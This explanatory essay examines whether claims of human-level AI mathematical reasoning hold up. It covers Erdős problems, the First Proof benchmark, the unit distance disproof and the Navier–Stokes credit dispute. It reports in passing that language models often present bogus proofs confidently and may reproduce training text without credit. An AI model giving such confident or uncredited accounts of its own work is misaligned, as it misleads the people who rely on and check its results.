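# Do claims of human-level and superhuman AI reasoning hold up? Evidence from open mathematical problems and benchmarks

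## What is claimed, and five questions to ask of any claim

AI developers claim that their newest systems reason as well as human experts, or better. They support the claim mainly with test scores and solutions to mathematical problems that people had failed to solve. The systems are large language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text to produce more text. Developers then train them to work through problems in long chains of steps. The best known come from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

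Much of the argument about AI reasoning relies on mathematics because a proof is either correct or not, and people can usually find out which. Few other kinds of expert work are like that. An OpenAI researcher told Scientific American in 2025 that the tasks that matter for artificial general intelligence "won't be easy to judge as correct or not". One of the company's models had by then reached gold-medal standard on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Mathematics, where claims about reasoning are easiest to check, may therefore not be much like the fields where people want to rely on AI reasoning.

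### Problems, conjectures, proofs and counterexamples

An open problem is a mathematical question with no known published answer. In the 17th century, Pierre de Fermat considered whether positive whole numbers a, b and c can satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. (For n = 2 they can, as in 3² + 4² = 5².) The question stayed open for more than 350 years, until Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s that they cannot. On a website that lists open problems, "open" means only that the people who maintain the list do not know of an answer. AI developers most often use erdosproblems.com, where the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects the questions of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian who posed thousands of them before he died in 1996. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how Bloom's private catalogue became an informal testing ground for the industry.

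A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians believe or propose but have not proved. Leonhard Euler conjectured in 1769 that four fifth powers of positive whole numbers never add up to another fifth power.

A proof is an argument that shows a statement is true in every case it covers. For example, the sum of two odd numbers is always even. Any odd number can be written as 2a + 1, where a is a whole number, so the sum of two of them is (2a + 1) + (2b + 1) = 2(a + b + 1), which is even. Testing a million pairs would not prove this, because an untested pair might still have an odd sum.

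A counterexample is an object that satisfies a conjecture's conditions but not its conclusion, and a single one is enough to refute it. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin found one for Euler's conjecture:

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

A computer search settled a conjecture almost two centuries old by running through cases as people had instructed it to. That success was no reason to think the computer could do anything else. A solved problem is evidence of reasoning only when something is known about how the solution was found.

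### A test score, a solved problem and a claim of general ability

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them, so that people can compare one system with another. First Proof is a small example. Its organisers took ten problems that mathematicians had solved privately but not published, and gave them to AI systems. For the second round, in June 2026, 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade the answers. As Johnson (2026), in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, reported, seven of the ten problems received at least one correct solution from the four systems. (The seven is a joint score. It does not follow that any one system solved seven.)

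A test score counts a model's failures as well as its successes, but people already have the answers, and the model may have seen them. That should not be possible with an open problem, but readers cannot tell from one solved problem how often the same model fails. Developers like to present both kinds of evidence. On one page, OpenAI reported GPT-5.2's score on FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, and described how GPT-5.2 Pro helped settle an open question in statistics about whether collecting more data reliably gives better results.

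Neither is a claim of general reasoning ability, which would cover problems that nobody has yet given the model. Such a claim is a capability claim, a statement that a system can do a certain kind of task. A report that the system did one such task once is much weaker. The scope of a capability claim depends on generality, the degree to which an ability carries over to new problems, other wordings and other fields.

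A result can overstate a model's ability even on the test itself. An artefact is an apparent ability that comes from how a test was built, run or reported. The first round of First Proof, in February 2026, nearly produced one. The organisers had checked that the answers were not available, but Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reports that a partial proof for one problem soon turned up in an archived copy of the website of Martin Hairer, the mathematician who had set it. A model that found or remembered that page could have been credited with reasoning it had not done.

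### The dispute

One side reads the recent results as evidence of broad reasoning at or above expert level. When an OpenAI model refuted a famous conjecture of Erdős in May 2026, the number theorist Arul Shankar called current models "capable of having original ingenious ideas". Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) quotes the remark from OpenAI's announcement. Alex Kontorovich, chair of mathematics at Rutgers University, said a human would get "an instant Fields Medal", the highest honour in the subject, for a later OpenAI proof, according to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026). OpenAI also stressed that the May result came from a general-purpose model rather than one trained specifically for mathematics, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old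 Math Problem*. If the model wasn't built for mathematics, its success there looks more like evidence of a wider ability.

Skeptics think these successes were shaped largely by the choice of problems, the tests and the reporting. Bloom told Physics World that AI did much better at some types of mathematics than others and, as far as Bloom knew, had done nothing interesting in category theory, a very abstract branch. After the 2025 Olympiad result, experts cited by The Decoder questioned how far it would carry over to other fields, and critics complained that OpenAI had disclosed too little about the model's training data and costs. Hairer, who also has a Fields Medal, told Johnson that everybody was impressed, but that the models are sometimes wrong and it takes a lot of effort to convince yourself that they are right.

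Any opinion in this dispute needs a date, because the results changed within months. In October 2025, ChatGPT was finding forgotten solutions to Erdős problems, which some OpenAI staff had promoted as breakthroughs. By January 4, 2026, two young enthusiasts had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve an Erdős problem for which nobody could find an earlier solution. In February, Scientific American still judged AI "nowhere near being able to solve major open problems". On May 20, OpenAI announced a refutation of Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described a failed attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest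 problem* said the problem was no closer to being solved than it had been a week earlier. On September 8, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven problems with a million-dollar prize. On October 6, it released 722 papers on 372 open problems. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's model Claude. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

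Forecasts of what AI could not do have held up poorly, some of them for only months. The complaints about selection, testing and reporting don't depend on what the next model can solve, so someone can accept every one of these theorems and still ask what they are evidence of.

### Five questions

Much of the confusion comes from accepting or rejecting a claim as a whole. It helps to ask five questions separately. Is the result correct? Does it answer the intended problem? Is it new? How much of the work did the machine do? How typical is the result for that machine?

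Correctness comes first because language models write bad proofs as fluently as good ones. Lauren Williams, one of the First Proof organisers, told Scientific American that a model will come up with a solution 90 percent of the time and sound confident about it. The mathematician Daniel Litt looked over many of the proofs in circulation during the February round and found them largely bogus. Experts can read a proof and look for gaps, or someone can write a formal proof in a programming language that lets a computer check every step down to the basic rules of logic, as *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains. Most AI-generated formal proofs are written in Lean.

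A correct proof can prove the wrong statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example. Suppose Fermat's claim is written as "for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ". In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this statement is false. A system that refuted it would be correct, but would not have refuted what Fermat claimed. The computer will not catch this, because the mismatch is between the code and what a person meant.

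Whether a result is new depends on the existing literature, so checking the argument can't settle it. In December 2025 a student announced that AI had solved an open Erdős problem without human help. Within hours, another user of Bloom's site pointed out that Erdős had resolved it in a 1977 paper.

The machine's share of the work varies widely, even between results with similar headlines. Liam Price, an amateur, gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the statement of an Erdős problem that had resisted people for 60 years, and it returned a proof. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that it obtained most of its October results from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Alpöge's work with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis took months of repeated, expert-guided effort, according to coverage collected in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis,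 checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). People may contribute by choosing the problem, supplying hints, discarding bad attempts or repairing the final argument. Computing power is a separate factor. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI used roughly 10,000 agents at a cost it put in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The machine may still have done nearly all the work, but a chatbot subscriber gets far less computing power.

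To judge whether a result is typical, a reader needs to know how often the model failed. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results, which its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* calls a selection, and put the cost of each below $2,000. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, noticed that OpenAI did not say on how many other problems it had spent $2,000 without getting a result. A model that solves one problem in a hundred will produce about ten solutions from a thousand problems, and a model that solves half will produce about ten from twenty, so the same announcement could describe either model.

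### One invented claim

Suppose that in 2024 a company had announced: "Our model has proved the Erdős–Straus conjecture, which had been open since 1948. It now reasons at the level of a research mathematician." The conjecture is real, and in 2024 nobody had a proof. It concerns fractions with 4 on top. For every whole number n from 2 upwards, it should be possible to write 4/n as 1/a + 1/b + 1/c, where a, b and c are positive whole numbers. For instance, 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20. The rest of the story is made up. The company publishes a proof with three cases, and a formal version passes the checks in Lean:

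- If n = 2k, then 4/n = 1/k + 1/(2k) + 1/(2k).
- If n = 4k − 1, then 4/n = 1/(2k) + 1/(2k) + 1/(kn).
- If n = 4k + 1, then 4/n = 1/(2k) + 1/(2k) − 1/(kn).

Every n from 2 upwards falls under one of these, and a little algebra confirms all three equations. The proof is correct.

The argument does not prove the conjecture, though, because its last line contains a minus sign. The formal statement allows a, b and c to be any nonzero integers, while Erdős and Straus required them to be positive. The argument gives positive values when n is even or of the form 4k − 1, but not when n is in the series 5, 9, 13 and so on, which contains a quarter of all whole numbers.

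Mathematicians have long known that the problem is trivial if negative fractions are allowed, which is why the conjecture requires positive ones.

The claim does very well on the question of how much of the work the model did. Suppose the company releases the full record, and it contains one prompt, no hints and no human edits. The model then did all the work. This is often the part of an announcement that impresses people most, but the result here is still neither new nor the one anybody wanted.

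How typical the result is, nobody outside the company can tell, because it has not said how many other conjectures it gave the model.

In another version of the story, the same model finds positive fractions for the missing quarter a year later, after a number theorist has spent three months steering it away from dead ends. The proof is correct and new, and it answers the intended problem. But the number theorist shares the credit, and the company still keeps secret how many attempts on other conjectures failed. The company could fairly say that its model helped to prove the Erdős–Straus conjecture. To say that the model reasons at the level of a research mathematician, the company would have to show how the model performs on problems the company did not pick.

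## Announced solutions that were already in the literature

A model can correctly solve an "open" problem whose solution somebody else published decades ago. This happened repeatedly with the Erdős problems in late 2025 and early 2026, most famously with ten that OpenAI staff promoted in October 2025.

### Ten problems in October 2025

That month, Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, came across problem 339 on Bloom's website, which looked too easy to still be open. With similar problems, Sawhney had usually found an existing solution after enough searching on Google. This time Sawhney asked ChatGPT, which found a paper containing the solution. Sawhney then contacted Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, and together they used ChatGPT to find lost solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11 (Howlett, 2026, *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős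 problems, moving closer to transforming math*).

The first public post was accurate. On October 12 Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 Pro was "superhuman at literature search" and had "solved" (Bubeck's quotation marks) problem 339 by realizing that it had been solved 20 years before. Sellke then posted the ten problems, describing them as "listed as open", and reported significant partial progress on the other 11. Then Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", and that all of them had been open for decades. eWeek's *Math-etic! GPT-5’s Math ‘Breakthrough’ Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) sets out the posts in order. Weil's post changed Sellke's "listed as open" to "previously unsolved". The phrase "found solutions" made this worse, because it can mean either finding solutions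 in the literature or working them out. The Decoder complained that Bubeck also used the phrase despite knowing what GPT-5 had contributed.

Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found good references that solved the problems, and Bloom had personally been unaware of them. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing. Weil's post and most of the others disappeared, and the researchers admitted their mistake.

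Much of the confusion came from the word "open", which on Bloom's site describes only what Bloom knows of the literature. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) quote a slightly fuller definition, roughly that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find it. A problem can be open in this sense even if nobody has seriously tried to solve it. In January 2026 the site had 1,179 problems, collected from more than 1,000 scattered papers, so it's not surprising that Bloom had missed some solutions.

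### Forgotten papers and the count of solved problems

Defenders of the October work replied that finding forgotten papers is useful in itself. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, saw this kind of search as the most immediate use of AI in mathematics, according to The Decoder. Such searches help most where authors use different words for the same thing.

The numbers support this. From the start of 2024 to the end of August 2025, the status of 111 problems on Bloom's site changed from "open" to "solved", Quanta Magazine reported. That is between five and six a month, and some of those solutions were old ones too. Tao later started a public web page that records what AI has contributed to Erdős problems. By mid-February 2026, as Howlett reported from that page, AI tools had helped to move about 100 problems into the "solved" column since October, or roughly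 25 a month. (More people were also looking by then.)

In February, a company could have truthfully said that AI had helped resolve 100 Erdős problems, but most of that help was literature search. In many other cases, a model combined existing theorems, often in a long exchange with a mathematician. Howlett knew of at least two cases in which a model, with little human input, had produced an original proof for a previously unsolved problem.

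Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks it is a mistake to call the models just a search engine. One of them had pointed to a result that let Sutherland prove something after being stuck. Recognizing a problem's solution in a paper that states it in other terms also takes some understanding of the problem. Still, the old papers already contained the hard part of the reasoning. These cases are therefore only weak evidence that the models can do what mathematicians do, although they give mathematicians a good reason to use the models.

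### Looking for an earlier solution

Feng and colleagues, a team led by Google DeepMind, ran an AI agent on the Erdős problems in December 2025. The last step was the most laborious, because they had to check whether the solutions were already in the literature and whether they answered the intended questions. At one stage they thought the agent had found nine new solutions by itself. The number fell to five as they searched further and asked outside experts, but mathematical errors were not the reason.

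The obvious first step is to search by name, using the problem's number, the word "Erdős" and the technical terms in the statement. This finds papers whose authors knew which problem they were solving. It should have been enough for problem 333, which Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge student, announced as solved in December 2025 although Erdős had already resolved it. Barreto then asked everyone on the site to put more effort into literature search, and admitted to having made this mistake twice.

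Many published solutions to Erdős problems do not mention Erdős. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers problem 1089, though the paper's authors do not seem to have noticed the connection. In 1947, Marshall Hall published a counterexample to the conjecture in problem 707, decades before Erdős posed it. People have to search for such papers by idea, for example by restating the problem in the vocabulary of a neighbouring field or by looking for a more general theorem that includes it as a special case. Language models are good at this kind of search, so the best way to check one model's claim of a new solution may be to ask another model for references.

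Another way to find an earlier solution is to search for the new proof's lemmas, the smaller results that most proofs rely on. If the main lemma is already known, the paper that contains it, or a later paper that cites it, may contain the rest of the proof. Some earlier results are very hard to find. Neel Somani used AI to obtain an elegant proof for problem 281, which Erdős and Ronald Graham had posed in 1980. A commenter, KoishiChan, later noticed that the problem could be solved easily with a theorem by a mathematician named Rogers. Hardly anyone had cited that theorem, and it does not seem to be available online.

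DeepMind's team consulted specialists whenever a proof was correct but possibly old, since specialists may remember an earlier solution that a search engine has no record of. The team also read the agent's reasoning logs to make sure that it had not copied a published solution. Such logs can show what a model looked up while working but not what it absorbed in training, and Feng and colleagues warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces something from its training text without credit.

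A search can confirm that an earlier solution exists, but it can't rule one out. The organisers of First Proof, for example, missed a partial proof on Hairer's website. Feng and colleagues call their classification "at best, an upper bound on novelty". They find it highly plausible that people had already discovered the remaining solutions but left them unpublished because nobody considered them important enough.

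That doubt is much weaker for a famous problem. Specialists had worked on the unit distance conjecture for decades and would probably have heard if one of them had refuted it. An obscure problem may have no specialists, and most early AI successes were on obscure problems.

### Old results, short steps and new methods

DeepMind's agent found a simple counterexample to Problem 397, and GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a system made by the startup Harmonic, later found the same one. The problem then turned out to be a variant of one from the 2012 test for selecting China's Olympiad team. The systems may have worked out the answer or seen it in training.

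Problem 728, which Barreto and Liam Price solved with GPT-5.2 Pro that January, is better evidence of AI reasoning because nobody could find an earlier solution. But Barreto, who is also one of Feng's co-authors, stresses that the argument closely follows earlier human ones. It appears to draw on work by the mathematician Pomerance.

At the end of January, Feng and colleagues listed the eight Erdős problems that, as far as they knew, a language model had fully solved by itself with a new solution: 205, 281, 401, 543, 652, 728, 729 and 1051. According to Barreto, the solutions to 205, 401, 728 and 729 all stay close to earlier human work. The solution to 652 follows immediately from published results, and Rogers's theorem undercut the claim that the solution to 281 was new. That leaves 543 and 1051. For 1051, the team found no human argument that had obviously inspired the model, although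 the proof uses a classical idea. They tentatively called it an early example of AI resolving a "slightly non-trivial" open Erdős problem by itself.

Short steps from known theorems have value, and mathematicians publish many of them, but they also indicate the level of the work. Experts on DeepMind's own team judged that none of its five new solutions would have made a research paper, and that some were at the level of exercises for graduate students. The team thought that the right expert could easily have solved any of the five problems.

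Results from the following months are harder to dismiss in this way. Price gave GPT-5.4 Pro the 60-year-old problem about sets in which no number divides another. Mathematicians had followed Erdős in starting from probability, but the model took a different route to a proof that fills less than a page. Physics World noted that earlier solutions by language models had used standard techniques and that this one did not. In May, OpenAI's refutation of the unit distance conjecture used existing tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Within days, according to Quanta Magazine, other mathematicians had solved further problems with related techniques, which suggests that the approach was new to them.

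Skeptics who called the AI solutions derivative were mostly right in January 2026, but by the end of May that description no longer fit the best ones.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

OpenAI released the first published solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on September 8, 2026, and a computer has checked the proof in Lean. There is a dispute over whether the proof draws on the drafts of two mathematicians who were working on nearly the same thing. A literature search can't find those drafts because they were unpublished.

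The problem asks whether the equations of fluid flow allow a "blowup", in which a fluid that starts out moving smoothly reaches unlimited speed in a finite time. Two of the four official versions let an outside force push the fluid, provided the force is also smooth, without jumps or kinks. The Madrid mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years building blowups with an outside force. Each step of their method adds a small, rapidly varying correction to the flow, and the existing flow amplifies the correction until it dominates, just in time for the next step (Tao, 2026). By 2023 they had a blowup for a version of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. But combining infinitely many corrections could leave them with a force that was no longer smooth, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

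Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic set out to fix this using several language models, including Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex. According to Buckmaster, on August 15 they obtained a blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force. They released the result just before midnight on September 7, in a much rougher state than they had wanted, because word of their progress had reached OpenAI. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof about 12 hours later.

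Buckmaster found this suspicious. Almost nobody else was trying to produce a blowup with a smooth force, and Buckmaster did not believe that a model would find that approach within days from the problem statement alone. The pair had also put all their drafts into Codex. Buckmaster asked OpenAI staff whether the new model had been trained on those sessions or had access to them, and they replied that it did not look up user data. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports that Buckmaster asked again about training and got no answer. Buckmaster does not claim to know whether OpenAI used the drafts, and wrote, "I am not accusing anyone of anything." According to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*, Buckmaster has called for an independent investigation.

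OpenAI denies that it used the pair's work. According to its *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), its researchers heard rumours on September 1 that someone had solved two of the million-dollar problems. They decided to try a new internal model on all the problems still open, and gave different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem, including those with an outside force, to separate groups of agents. The company wrote that neither its researchers nor the agents saw any of the pair's work before it was public. It also acknowledged that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first to solve the Euler problem with a force. Bubeck added that OpenAI's team had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics and could not have contributed meaningfully to the mathematics, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*.

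OpenAI first said that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. A day later it told The New York Times that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not possibly have influenced the system, in training or otherwise. That period starts in early July, so the second statement covers the August breakthrough but not the earlier part of the project, though Buckmaster says progress was slow for most of that time.

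Comparing the proofs does not settle whether Buckmaster's suspicion is right. On the way to Navier–Stokes, OpenAI's agents also solved an Euler problem with no outside force, and Bubeck said their method was totally different from the pair's. Scientific American reported that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution did follow a method similar to the pair's. But both groups relied heavily on public work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet. Either their use of this public work or what Buckmaster suspects would be enough to explain the resemblance.

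Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, confirmed that the company tried the problem because it had heard a rumour that Anthropic's models had solved one of the million-dollar problems. The rumour helped prompt OpenAI to set thousands of agents to work on the problem, but it was wrong, as the pair had not solved Navier–Stokes. Tao worries that mathematicians will now stop sharing promising ideas, since a rumour can be enough for someone else to finish the work first with AI. Axios raised the question of whether people can trust a laboratory when they use its tools on unpublished research.

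The two sides also disagree about their private conversations. Buckmaster says that Bubeck twice wanted Alpöge removed from authorship and made a remark about ruining Buckmaster's career, which Buckmaster took as a threat. Bubeck says they were discussing authorship of a possible rewrite of OpenAI's own proof, which a competitor's employee should not sign. He denies ever asking to remove Alpöge's name from Alpöge's own work, but apologized for the remark. TNW could not verify either account.

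In November Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof of blowup that needs no outside force, unlike OpenAI's theorem. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, described the proof as following one of the expected paths, which is to build an approximate solution numerically and then prove that an exact one lies nearby. Alpöge and Buckmaster's proof gives no information about how OpenAI found its own in September.

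Fortnow (2026) observed in *Navier-Stokes and Lean* that mathematicians have begun to use Lean files as time-stamps, to claim a theorem before they have written it up properly. A dated file can show who had a proof first, but not where the ideas came from. To determine that, TNW pointed out, outsiders would need to know which OpenAI products and plans the pair used and whether the company could train on that data. They would also need to see the agents' logs.

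## Proofs checked by expert readers

For most of the history of mathematics, the only way to check a proof was to read it. Journals still check proofs this way. An editor sends a paper to a few specialists, called referees, who may spend months looking for mistakes before they recommend it for publication.

### How referees read

Referees rarely give every line the same attention. Most of a long proof is routine, so they first look for the key lemma, the step that overcomes the obstacle in earlier attempts. If people have failed to solve a problem for decades, a proof without such a step is suspicious.

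Referees also check that the proof meets the conditions of each theorem it cites. For example, a continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1 always has a largest value if the interval includes its endpoints. Without the endpoints, it may not have one. The function 1/x, for example, grows without limit as x approaches 0. A proof that cites the theorem for an interval without endpoints therefore has a gap, even though the theorem is true and the citation is real.

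Referees can catch other mistakes by checking small and extreme cases. A well-known joke proof concludes that all horses have the same colour. Suppose that any n horses share a colour, and take n + 1 horses. All the horses but the first share a colour, and so do all but the last. These two groups overlap, so all n + 1 horses match. This argument works for every n except 1, when each group is a single horse and the groups don't overlap. A referee who tries the smallest case will find the mistake in seconds.

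A proof can also be circular. For example, someone could "prove" Pythagoras' theorem from the formula sin²x + cos²x = 1, which is itself a consequence of the theorem. In research mathematics, the circular reasoning may span several papers, which makes it much harder to spot.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, describes this kind of reading as a dialogue between a prover and a skeptic, an idea that comes from the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes. The prover tries to establish a claim, and the skeptic refuses to believe it until the argument leaves no choice.

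Errors in proofs by language models are harder to spot than errors in human proofs. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Litt describes two typical errors. A model cites a real result but overstates it, or it makes a crucial mistake deep inside a tedious calculation. Human authors make both errors too, but their bad proofs are often badly written as well, which gives referees a reason to be suspicious.

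### The unit distance conjecture

The disproof of the unit distance conjecture has the best-documented expert reading of any AI proof. When OpenAI announced the result in May 2026, it said that a group of external mathematicians had checked the proof. Nine mathematicians described the argument and gave their views on it in a companion paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026).

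The problem is to place n points in the plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with spacing 1, each point away from the edge has four neighbours at distance 1, which gives about 2n pairs. Erdős got more pairs by shrinking the grid. With a spacing of 1/5, a point is at distance 1 from the points five steps away along its row or column, and also from those three steps away along one axis and four along the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². That makes 12 neighbours at distance 1 and about 6n pairs. With a spacing of 1/√1105, each point away from the edge has 32 such neighbours.

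This advantage grows without limit as the grid gets larger, but extremely slowly. Erdős's grids give about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a constant, so the exponent approaches 1 as n grows. He conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better, meaning that for any fixed ε > 0, the number of pairs is below n^(1 + ε) once n is large enough. The best proven upper bound, n^(4/3), dates from 1984. OpenAI's model disproved the conjecture by showing that, for some fixed ε > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of points with at least n^(1 + ε) pairs.

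Noga Alon, one of the nine, thinks it is fair to say that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about this problem. Erdős offered $500 for an answer either way.

The construction starts from Erdős's grid. If each point (x, y) is written as the complex number x + iy, two points are one unit apart when their difference has absolute value 1. The grid points are then the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers. The prime 5 factors into Gaussian integers as (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing one factor by the other gives (3 + 4i)/5, which has absolute value 1 because 3² + 4² = 5², as in the 3-4-5 triangle. Other primes, such as 13 and 17, factor in the same way. Each one adds a choice between two factors, so k primes give at least 2^k numbers of absolute value 1. But each new prime also requires a finer grid with more points, which keeps Erdős's exponent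 close to 1.

The model kept the primes fixed and changed the number system. The Gaussian integers belong to a number field of degree 2, and there are number fields of every higher degree. In a suitable sequence of fields, one fixed prime splits into more and more factors, so the supply of numbers with absolute value 1 grows exponentially with the degree. The discriminant measures how thinly the field's integers are spread out, and the class number measures how badly unique factorization fails. If these two quantities grow too fast, they cancel the gain. The model therefore used infinite towers of fields in which the discriminant does not grow too fast, which also limits the class number. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had shown in the 1960s that such towers exist.

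Each number in such a field has f complex coordinates, where f is half the degree. The construction takes all the field's suitably scaled integers whose coordinates lie within a fixed bound and keeps one coordinate of each as a point in the plane. In the fields the model used, if one coordinate of a number has absolute value 1, they all do, so many of the unit differences stay within the bound. There are at most A^f points and at least B^f pairs at distance 1, for constants B > A. The number of pairs is therefore at least the number of points raised to the power log B / log A. This power is greater than 1 and does not shrink as f grows, which refutes the conjecture.

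#### What the readers checked

Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney, by then both at OpenAI, asked Litt to check the proof because Litt knew the work of Golod and Shafarevich. Litt was soon convinced. Alon and colleagues wrote their own version of the proof, built around two lemmas. One counts the numbers of absolute value 1, and the other turns them into points in the plane. Applying the counting lemma to a small case, the Gaussian integers, recovers Erdős's grid.

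The theorem of Golod and Shafarevich is a good example of a citation that needs checking. It concerns a group, an algebraic object that here describes the symmetries of the whole tower. Mathematicians can specify a group by generators and relations, which are equations that the generators satisfy. The tower is infinite if the number of relations is at most a quarter of the square of the number of generators. The companion paper's example has 5 generators and at most 6 relations, so the theorem narrowly applies, because 25/4 is 6.25. The example requires one prime, 101, to split all the way up the tower. Requiring a second prime to split could add a seventh relation, in which case the theorem would no longer guarantee an infinite tower.

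Anyone who wanted to know whether the result was right had to follow the argument, because no drawing or computer experiment could have helped. In the companion paper's example, the exponent exceeds 1 by about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, so it would take about 2 to the power 1.6 × 10³⁷ points for the guaranteed number of pairs to reach even twice the number of points. Will Sawin, another of the nine, later raised the excess to 0.014, the Mathematical Association of America (MAA) reported, but even then it takes some 3 × 10²¹ points.

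Expert readers could check the proof because it was short. Victor Wang wrote that the complete argument takes a few pages for someone with one or two semesters of graduate algebraic number theory, and that this made checking relatively smooth. People might have been less willing to work through the details of a longer proof. Others have since formalized the proof in Lean. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line version that assumes two older results, one of them from Golod and Shafarevich. Its developers compared both statements with the original sources by hand, so this formal proof still relies partly on expert reading.

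#### What the readers added

The model's proof was correct but more complicated than necessary. It used many primes, each to the first power, and had to make them all split without letting the discriminant grow too much. After reading it, Sawin noticed that a single prime works if it is raised to a high enough power. The nine readers also pointed out that an existing theorem by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna supplies infinitely many primes of the right kind, which would have made the most delicate balancing in the proof unnecessary.

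Melanie Matchett Wood complained that OpenAI's paper did not properly cite closely related earlier ideas. Such an omission by a human author would suggest that they didn't know the earlier work, but a model may have learned it in training. The nine expert readers traced the paper's main ideas to their sources, as a referee would, although checking the logic alone would not have required this.

The expert readers could also explain why people had missed the construction. According to Sawin, the natural way to generalize Erdős's grid is to pick one other number field and take more and more of its points. Every such field gives exactly Erdős's bound, so nothing suggests trying a sequence of fields of growing degree. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using fields of bounded degree. He had also thought of letting the degree grow, but it seemed "very scary". Most specialists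 had not looked for a counterexample because they believed Erdős was right.

The nine differ on how much ability the result demonstrates. Shankar took it as evidence of original ideas, and Timothy Gowers would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, "without any hesitation". But Gowers also tried to estimate how many hints an expert would have needed to find the proof. The first would be to look for a counterexample and the second to try other number fields. He suspected the full list was fairly short, and shorter than the list for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's celebrated 2010 proof on the related problem of distinct distances. Wood thought the same group of experts would have found the counterexample a month earlier if somebody had asked them to look for one and they had spent as long looking as they spent reading the model's solution.

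Wood may be right, but nobody had assembled such a group in 80 years. The model worked on the unpopular side of the question and kept at it. According to the companion paper, it produced the mathematics in one go, and people then used Codex to improve the presentation. The result is strong evidence of what the model can do when a problem needs known tools in an unexpected place, but weaker evidence about problems that require new theory. Wood warned that it also leaves out the times when an AI claimed a proof and was wrong.

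### Corrections to the October papers

Nine prominent mathematicians examined the unit distance proof. Five months later, OpenAI released 722 papers in one day, too many for a group that size to examine in the same way.

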